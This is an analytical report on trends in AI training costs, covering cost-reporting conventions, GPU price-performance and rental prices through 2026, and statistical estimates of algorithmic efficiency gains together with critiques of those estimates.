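Suppose a company reports that a model cost $50 million, including all its experiments. Two years later, another company repeats the final run with the same method and at the same chip prices, but reports only the $5 million it paid to rent the chips for that run. The final run cost the same both times, but the reported cost fell tenfold, or 3.2-fold a year.

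Comparisons of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, can mix cost conventions. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the rental estimate of $78 million for GPT-4 uses the same convention for both models and gives a 14-fold fall, or about 4.5-fold a year. Using the $500 million of total investment instead gives a 90-fold fall, or 13-fold a year, and using the purchase price of the cluster gives a fall of over 140-fold, or 17-fold a year. The most misleading comparison is between R1's $294,000, which excludes the cost of its base model, and Altman's "much more" than $100 million for GPT-4, which gives a fall of over 340-fold.

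Even two costs based on GPU rental can be misleading to compare if they assume different hourly prices. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours to train and performed about as well as V3 or worse. V3 needed one-eleventh as many GPU-hours. But the 2025 AI Index, as shown in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, put the cost of the Llama model at $170 million, or about $5.50 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is $5.6 million, at $2 per GPU-hour, so the cost appears to fall 30-fold. Almost a factor of three comes from the difference in hourly price.

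Comparing only the final runs of two models can still mislead, because a developer can move work out of the final run and into experiments. GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop overall, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Measuring in chip-hours or FLOP avoids the disagreements over rents and depreciation, but it also misses the work moved into experiments if it covers only the final run.

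## Evidence from the price of computing hardware

Over the decade to 2025, a dollar bought roughly 30–50% more computation each year. Then rental prices for AI chips began to rise, and by October 2026 renting the same chip for an hour cost far more than it had a year earlier.

### Peak speed per dollar

The simplest measure is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. At its 2025 price of about $26,000, that is 38 billion FLOP a second per dollar. For renters, the measure is FLOP per dollar of rent, which is at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for an H100 at $2 an hour.

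The usual estimate, from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, is that leading data-centre chips deliver about 30% more performance per dollar each year. Epoch AI prices each of these chips at an eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, which includes the links between the chips, and adjusts for inflation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a similar rate of 32% a year since the early 2010s, a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The rate is also similar for GPUs made for machine learning and for general ones. ALLPCB, an electronics site, gives doubling times of 2.1 years (39% a year) and 2.5 years (32% a year) respectively.

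A newer series from Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. It covers 24 types of chip and shows performance per dollar rising 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or about 40% a year if only the first and last quarters are compared. The gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Three years with nearly all the gain in one jump are a weak basis for estimating a long-run rate.

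Whole machines have improved at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, their performance per watt by 1.34 and their hardware cost by 1.9. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, though this estimate combines the errors in all three.

| Source | Hardware covered | Period | Yearly gain per dollar |
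|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | AI chips | 2006–2021 | about 41% |
| Rahman | leading data-centre chips, with servers | published 2024 | about 30% |
| Epoch AI | successive generations of AI chips | early 2010s to 2026 | about 32% |
| Epoch AI | all AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% (90% interval 36–66%) |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | whole AI supercomputers | to early 2025 | about 40% (calculated) |

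These gains come from new chips much more than from price cuts on old ones. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of only 7% a year. A developer who can't get the newest generation therefore misses most of the improvement.

### Lower precision

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, and then to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go further. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 over four years gains an extra 19% a year in speed during that time and nothing afterwards.

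Chips have also become faster at a fixed numerical precision. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 36% a year. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew more slowly, by around 20% a year, and that lower precision and tensor cores (circuits specialised for the multiplications in neural networks) brought further gains. These figures are per chip, and chips have become more expensive, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly.

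Comparing just two chips can make the trend look much faster. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100, from 2016, according to Epoch AI. That is an improvement of 60% a year, about twice the long-run rate. But the P100 had no tensor cores, and adding them was a one-time improvement.

Epoch AI's sales series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits to adjust for precision. An H100 does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so it scores the same either way. The correction works less well for Nvidia's GB300, which made up over half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is faster than the earlier GB200 only at 4 bits, and the series appears to use its 4-bit speed. For a training run at 8 or 16 bits, its score should be about a third lower. With that change, the growth between the first and last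 quarters falls from about 40% a year to about 30%, which matches the older estimate.

### Peak speed and real speed

No training run reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some software uses them inefficiently. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves.

Published training times give an estimate of utilisation. If Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, as it reportedly did for the smaller Llama 3 70B, the run took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It used 30.84 million H100-hours, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion FLOP a second, or a third of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the same calculation for its pre-training gives about 340 trillion FLOP a second per chip. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which doubles the peak, so its utilisation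 was about 17%.

The two runs got almost the same speed from each chip, even though one of them used a format that is listed as twice as fast. The 8-bit format may still have helped DeepSeek, because other factors could have offset some of the gain. DeepSeek's H800 chips have slower links than the H100, and a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time is harder to run efficiently. Still, a builder may not get the full listed gain.

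At $2 an hour, the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla would cost about $330,000 at peak speed and $1 million at a third of peak speed. A less experienced team that reached 20% of peak speed would pay about $1.7 million.

If utilisation is below 100% but constant, it raises the cost of every run by the same factor and does not change the trend. But utilisation may fall, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a problem chip designers call the memory wall. If list performance per dollar rises 30% a year for three years while utilisation falls from 40% to 35%, the real gain is only 24% a year.

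### Large and small buyers

Companies that design their own chips get the most computation for their money. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but the TPU's price is what Google pays to have it made. Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit, and Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that its gross margin is about 75%.

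The big AI companies rent tens of thousands of chips at a time on contracts of four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). They can influence the design of the cluster, and their engineers can get more out of it. Smaller customers mostly rent for shorter periods. When chips ran short in early 2026, some providers stopped renting out single servers, and half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 Hopper chips had none left.

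SiliconANGLE (2026), citing price data from the firm Silicon Data, reports that longer contracts aren't always cheaper, because some companies pay extra to secure chips for the future. The choice of provider can affect the price more than the length of the contract. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon's cloud charged $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance (Westenberg, *Is Compute the New Oil?*, 2026). A small builder who needs a big provider could therefore pay twice as much as one who can bargain with a specialist.

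### Rents in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis found that H100 rents on one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Its index comes from a monthly survey of over 100 buyers and sellers, checked against transactions. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. The rise in China since October was smaller, at 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026).

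H100 rents kept rising over the summer. Silicon Data's rate rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August (UDN, *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, 2026). On 7 September, the trading platform Ornn put the rent at $3.28, up 22% in a month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). The last column of the table multiplies each rent by the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3.

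| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Cost of a run as long as V3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $4.7 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $6.6 million |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | cloud rental (Ornn, in 정) | $9.1 million |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | transactions (EconoTimes) | $7.6 million |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | advertised median (EconoTimes) | $9.8 million |

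These series all show prices rising, but they measure different things, so the exact rise is uncertain. The estimates for the newer B200 differ widely. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, reported a 120% rise between January and October (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Silicon Data reported a rise of less than 20%, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August.

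Renters couldn't avoid the increase by switching to newer chips. In September the B200 cost $6.75 an hour on Ornn, about 2.1 times as much as the H100. Its peak 16-bit speed is about 2.3 times as high, so the same computation cost only about 10% less than on an H100. That was still much more than it had cost on an H100 in October 2025.

Rents for AI chips fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises the report, one executive said multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. On-demand B200 rents fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The main indices still looked fairly stable in early December, but they mostly cover specialist providers, not the largest clouds (World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*). It is too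 early to tell whether the shortage has ended.

So the price of a fixed amount of computation has not kept falling for renters. Some H100 customers renewed in early 2026 at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, SemiAnalysis reports, so they gained nothing from hardware over that period. Nvidia's interim head, Colette Kress, told investors in November that some customers renewing Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. (Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value.)

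### Memory, power and export controls

Much of the rise came from demand, as more people used AI models. Higher memory prices added to it. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory chip to be four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters.

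Purchase prices rose as well. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation chip, went from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. Epoch AI's sales series ends in 2025, so it excludes these increases and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to late October 2026 and may raise performance per dollar again.

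Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run, but a shortage of it can leave chips unused. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) lists power shortages and higher borrowing costs as reasons new data centres have become slower and more expensive to build. The energy efficiency of chips has improved about as fast as their price per unit of computation has fallen, so a dollar's worth of chips still draws about as much power as before.

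US export controls make computation more expensive for buyers in China. According to Epoch AI, the H20, a chip Nvidia made for that market, gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100 in early 2025. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, a threefold gap takes about four years to close. Some chips evade the controls through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

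### A hardware factor for cost estimates

Over periods of five years or more, the evidence supports a hardware factor of about 1.3 a year, with a range of 1.2 to 1.5. The figure of 1.2 allows for falling utilisation and the end of easy gains from lower precision, while 1.5 matches the recent sales series. Over two or three years, a renter could easily see a factor of 1.0. The factor from October 2025 to October 2026 was only about 0.6, if one compares SemiAnalysis' $1.70 with the transaction price of $2.74.

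A long stall in hardware progress would matter less if algorithms improved quickly. If the compute needed for a fixed capability level falls 3-fold a year, the cost of matching a $10 million model drops to about $11,000 after five years when compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, and to $41,000 when it doesn't grow. The stall delays a tenfold fall in cost by only five months. If the compute needed falls just 1.6-fold a year, the cost after five years is about $260,000 with improving hardware and $950,000 without it, and the stall lengthens the time for a tenfold fall from a little over three years to almost five.

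## Statistical fits to a decade of published language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every eight months. The estimate comes from fitting one equation to models published between 2012 and 2023.

The method began with image recognition. Researchers had measured progress by picking a level of accuracy and finding how little compute later models needed to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the result can vary about tenfold with the level chosen. Early designs soon reach an easy level with more compute alone, which makes better algorithms look unimportant, but they may never reach a hard level with any realistic amount of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a level by fitting a curve to about a hundred models tested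 on ImageNet, with terms for compute, number of images and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

### An equation with the date in it

Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 language models, mostly from published papers. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and all four were available for about 231 of the models.

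They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let its two penalties, for limited model size and limited data, shrink over time:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L, N and D are again the loss, the parameters and the training tokens, Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are constants that the fit has to find:

- A and B set the size of the two penalties at the start, and they differ between the test texts.
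- α and β set how fast the penalties fall as developers enlarge the model or the training data.
- a and b set how fast the penalties fall each year when model and data stay the same size.

The preferred version has no floor, because the data were too noisy to pin one down and including it barely changed the halving time.

A later model with N parameters performs, in this equation, like an earlier one with more parameters. Its "effective" number of parameters grows at a rate of a/α a year, and the effective amount of data at b/β. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add up:

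halving time in years = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The preprint gives a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The rates are then 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for data, or 0.96 together, and the halving time is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. (The reported median is 8.4 months, from refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data.)

Nearly all the progress in this calculation comes from better use of data, but that split is unreliable because neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero. When one comes out higher in a resample, the other comes out lower, so only the total is reasonably stable. Even the total is sensitive, because calculating it involves dividing by very small exponents. With all else unchanged, the halving time would be 6.6 months if β were 0.03 and 10.7 months if it were 0.05.

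### How the interval changed

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation and tested each one by leaving out a model and predicting its loss. The preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the models left out, but several others did nearly as well. The researchers therefore reported results for both the preferred variant and a pool of variants, in a March 2024 preprint and then in a revised version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

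| Version | Variants included | Halving time | Interval | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 1.8- to 6.3-fold |
| Preprint | ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 1.6- to 256-fold |
| NeurIPS | preferred | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months (90%) | 2.1- to 12-fold |
| NeurIPS | pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months (95%) | 1.4- to 133-fold |

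In the NeurIPS summary, Ho and colleagues kept the preprint's halving time of 8 months but widened the interval from 5–14 months to 2–22, which they label there as 90%. Epoch AI's 2026 list of estimates gives the same study's result as 3-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. This appears to be the NeurIPS interval converted to yearly rates, since halving times of 22 and 2 months correspond to 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

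The interval is wider mostly because the summary now gives the pooled result, whose interval was already about as wide in the preprint. Epoch AI attributes the change to updated data. The pooled interval is better to use because it includes the uncertainty about which equation is right. Its fast end is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about it.

The revision also lowered the estimated saving from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data, from up to 4-fold in the preprint to 1.25- to 1.6-fold in the NeurIPS version.

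As a simpler check, the researchers looked for later models that matched particular older ones with less compute. In the NeurIPS version, this comparison gives halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for two reference models, which are longer than the fitted estimate but within the pooled interval.

### Scaling, algorithms and the transformer

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in loss came from larger models and more data, and how much from better methods. The answer depends on the order of the changes. For example, better methods may appear to contribute more if they come before the increase in model size. The researchers therefore used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

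*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms, with algorithms contributing a smaller share in recent models. In the preprint, better methods account for about 19% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to GPT-3, but only 7% of the gain from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-3. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives a more even split, with about 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data.

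Algorithms can account for a small share of the gains even if the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls rapidly, because training compute, which doubled about every six months, grew faster than algorithms improved. At the estimated rates, better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold.

The largest single advance was the transformer, a network design that came out in 2017 and soon replaced recurrent networks. To estimate its effect, the researchers added a factor that lowers a transformer's loss by the same percentage at every size. They estimated a reduction of 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute at a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The NeurIPS version raises this to 9.6 times (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Either gain equals roughly two years of progress at the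 average rate. The gain hardly changes with scale (it is 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP in the preprint), largely because the researchers assumed a constant percentage.

### When developers differ in their methods

In the equation, all developers have the same methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can badly bias the estimate. Differences between developers' methods would only add noise if they were unrelated to how much compute and data each developer used, but a developer that knows how good its methods are will take that into account when choosing those amounts.

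In a hypothetical example of the problem, a large developer and a small one each train a model in each of two successive years. The large developer's methods are twice as efficient as the small one's in both years, and both developers' methods become three times as efficient in the second year.

| Year | Developer | Compute | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
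| 1 | Large | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | Small | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | Large | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |

An analyst can see the compute and the performance of each model, but not the efficiency of the methods. Within each year, the large developer has 100 times as much compute as the small one and performs as if it had 200 times as much. The analyst attributes the whole difference to compute and concludes that a tenfold increase in compute raises effective compute by a factor of √200, or about 14. From year 1 to year 2, each developer's effective compute grows 30-fold. The analyst attributes 14-fold of this to the tenfold growth in compute, which leaves only a factor of 2.1 for better methods. Because the analyst overestimates the effect of compute, this factor converts to a compute saving of only 1.9-fold a year, compared with a true rate of 3-fold.

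If the large developer's methods were instead half as efficient as the small one's, the same reasoning would give 5.5-fold.

Ho and colleagues' estimate could be too low, because the developers with the most data and compute may also have the best engineers. It could also be too high, because a developer with better methods may be able to lead the market while spending less than its rivals. Whitfill considers the direction of the error hard to know.

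To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed that methods vary, so they only illustrate the possible bias.

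Whitfill also compares the fit with controlled training runs, in which every model uses the same methods. These runs give an exponent for data (β) of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so with the experimental exponent and the same b, progress would be about nine times slower. A halving time of eight months would become about six years, and the compute needed would fall about 1.1-fold a year.

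This ninefold correction is probably much too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of model sizes explains the gap, because the competing scaling laws have similar slopes over most of their data. Kaplan and colleagues also found a small exponent, about 0.05 for compute, in controlled runs. By Whitfill's formulas, selection alone could shrink the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 only if a developer with ten times as much data as a rival typically used methods about eight times less efficient, which seems far too strong a relationship.

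*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides direct evidence on how developers differ. It fits a similar equation to the MMLU-Pro benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with a separate term for each major developer. All ten major developers got more performance out of their compute than small developers did. The estimated advantage was 2.3-fold for DeepSeek and about 60-fold for Microsoft.

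That pattern suggests that a fit based only on the date gives too low an estimate, since major developers tend to have larger budgets. But Mertens and colleagues also find weak evidence that developers of larger models are less efficient, which would make the estimate too high. Their developer terms correct only part of the problem, because models from the same company also differ in efficiency. After adjustment for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are still 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

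Even with the developer terms, Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress cut the compute needed 7.5-fold between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the reduction is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

Anson Ho replied to Whitfill in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI. Ho accepts that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, because several methods and individual comparisons of models support this. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of these estimates come from historical data in which developers chose their own budgets, so they could share the same bias. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments that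 assign compute or algorithms at random.

### Compute rose along with the date

Training budgets grew throughout the period the study covers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Suppose every model in a given year used the same compute, budgets grew fourfold a year, and loss fell 5% a year. Either the extra compute or better methods could explain the whole fall, and no statistical technique could decide between the two explanations. Researchers can separate the two effects only by comparing large and small models from the same period, and Whitfill's objection undermines those comparisons.

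The equation also treats a year of progress as the same multiple of compute at every scale, which is wrong for scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a world in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. If the transformer's advantage over older networks is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at that of 2018, the fit could show an extra tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year, even though nobody invented anything new in that time.

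An analyst with enough models of different sizes from each year could detect this, because a small transformer from 2025 would be no better than an equally small one from 2018. Ho and colleagues did try variants of the equation in which the exponents change over time, so that the gain from compute can become steeper. These explained 88–91% of the variation in the models left out, almost the same as the preferred variant. The data therefore don't show whether new methods helped models of all sizes equally or mainly helped the large ones. (In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical gain to innovations that pay more at larger scale.)

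If most of the gain appears only in very large training runs, someone trying to match an old model on a small budget will save less than the average rate implies. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against applying the fit to models with small compute budgets. Ho and colleagues' average rate implies a 22,000-fold saving over nine years, but they never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold between two models in their data.

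### An average over models that are now old

The eight-month figure is best read as an average for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. It includes gains from better training data, which the method can't separate from gains from better algorithms, but leaves out post-training. It is also based only on how well models predict a few kinds of text, so it may miss improvements in reasoning or programming.

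Most of the models in the study are very different from current ones. Of the 230 models that the researchers used to estimate the transformer's value, 127 were not transformers. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Chinchilla used about 60 times as much compute as the top of that range, and Grok 4 used about 50,000 times as much.

The fit can't establish whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after five dates from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always faster, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they thought they had too little data to detect a modest change. Using an eight-month halving time for models trained in 2026 therefore assumes that a rate estimated largely from small, outdated networks still holds at the scale of modern ones.

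## Evidence from newer models that match older ones with less compute

Researchers can also look for newer models that match older ones and compare their training compute directly. This approach needs no equation linking loss to compute, and it works for the large models of the past few years, which the decade-long fits mostly leave out. It tends to show the required compute falling faster, often 10-fold a year or more, but a handful of models can change the estimate a lot.

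Aaron Scher applied the method across a wide range of scores in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.) Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis index, then an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis covers 80 models from March 2023 to September 2025. For each score, the calculation has four steps:

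1. List the models that reached at least that score, with their release dates and training compute.
2. Keep the earliest model, and then each later one that used less compute than any before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date.
4. Convert the slope to a yearly rate. If compute falls by s powers of ten a year, the yearly fall is 10^s.

Three models in the data reached a score of 60, and two of them set a record for the least compute used to do so. The first, released on 5 August 2025, used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure inferred from Scher's slope. The second, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September, used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute fell 1.3-fold in 55 days, a pace that would give a 5.7-fold fall (0.75 powers of ten) in a year. This rate depends entirely on a 30% gap between two compute figures, and Scher considers the methods behind such figures shaky.

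The table gives results for six of the scores. The total falls are calculated from Scher's slopes and dates.

| Score to reach | Models that reached it | Record models | Period | Total fall along the line | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 150-fold | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 190-fold | 210-fold |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 7.4-fold | 17-fold |
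| 45 | 15 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 330-fold | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 1.08-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 1.3-fold | 5.7-fold |

The median slope across the twelve scores with at least two record models is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated an average slope that gives more weight to scores with better data and excludes scores of 50 and above. That average is 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the study's title.

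The score of 45 has a large effect on the average. Without it, the average using the same weights is about 25-fold a year. The median is a better summary because one extreme slope barely affects it. MIRI reports that, after taking other research into account, Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Some features of the data make the fall look too fast. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker early models lacked either a score or a compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a model that scored far higher than 5. Underestimates of compute also distort the result more than overestimates, because a figure that is much too low can set a record, while one that is much too high usually drops out. An early version of the analysis found a fall of about 200-fold a year because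 the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

### Disputes over the starting models

One critic argued online that Scher's result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any competent developer that later matched these models would appear to have made rapid progress, even if it had gained little on the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

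Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold a year, but the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. At scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model sets the starting point, the estimates are 16- to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the size of the drop in the average was significant.

Grok 3 shows how the method can go wrong. It was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The method treats that gap as a week of progress, although AI training did not become ten times as efficient in that time. Even without Grok 3, the line for 45 falls about 3,000-fold a year, so other models also contribute to the extreme rate.

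Ho and colleagues describe a similar case in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, matched it with a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million, in a year.

Missing closed models can bias the estimated rate either way. OpenAI's o1 would probably have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute. If o1 used less than Grok 3, including it would flatten the line. At a score of 25, adding models with less certain compute estimates starts the line a month earlier and lowers the rate from 210-fold to 118-fold a year. But if a missing closed model reached an old level with very little compute, the true fall is faster than the estimate. The critic thought missing models more often make the estimate too low.

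### Thinking time and training to the test

The critic also had a more general reason to think the rates were too high. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions or trained on similar ones, and Scher accepted both as important limitations. If this exposure raised the newer models' scores as much as doubling their training compute would, a measured 16-fold fall in the compute needed over one year would really be 8-fold. If the fall were measured over six months instead, the same error would inflate the yearly rate fourfold.

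Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest setting, so part of the saving in training is offset by a higher cost of use. For example, Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, scored higher with 7.8 × 10²³, an 11-fold saving. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that the tests cost 11 times as much to run, about $38 instead of $3.40.

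However, the extra thinking doesn't explain all of the saving in training. Scher found that the two models were very close in capability before post-training. An 11-fold saving in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 46-fold a year, but this is based on one favourable pair of models from a single developer.

Scher thinks the cost of using a model matters little for catastrophic risks, because many attackers could afford it. Scher cites, for example, a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that current models are far from posing catastrophic risks, and that the cost does matter for useful tasks at the edge of their ability.

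The switch to reasoning was also partly a one-time gain. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a 10-fold saving in compute on some science and maths tests. The compute needed to reach a score of 20 fell about 150-fold in 28 months. If reasoning accounted for a factor of 10, the remaining factor of 15 would amount to only 3.2-fold a year. Reasoning's true share is unknown, but projecting the full rate forward assumes that developers will keep finding gains of this size.

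### Three rates from one set of models

Ho and colleagues got yearly rates of about 6-, 10- and 20-fold from their index of capabilities, using three different calculations. Their preferred one treats a model's ability as the sum of a part due to compute and a part due to its methods and data:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. Each generation of Llama used one recipe, so k can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation. The average across three generations was 0.168. The calculated value of b for the most capable models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

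Their direct calculation resembles Scher's. They sorted models into overlapping bands of ability, each 0.3 units wide, and tracked how compute fell within each band. The ten results range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. The two highest, 300-fold and 400-fold, come from neighbouring bands that share most of their range, so they are not independent evidence of very fast progress.

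The 20-fold result (95% interval 7 to 40) comes from a regression across all the models that estimates the effects of compute and release date together. Like the decade-long fits, it separates the two effects poorly. It estimates that better methods add 0.37 units of ability a year, which implies a k of only about 0.12.

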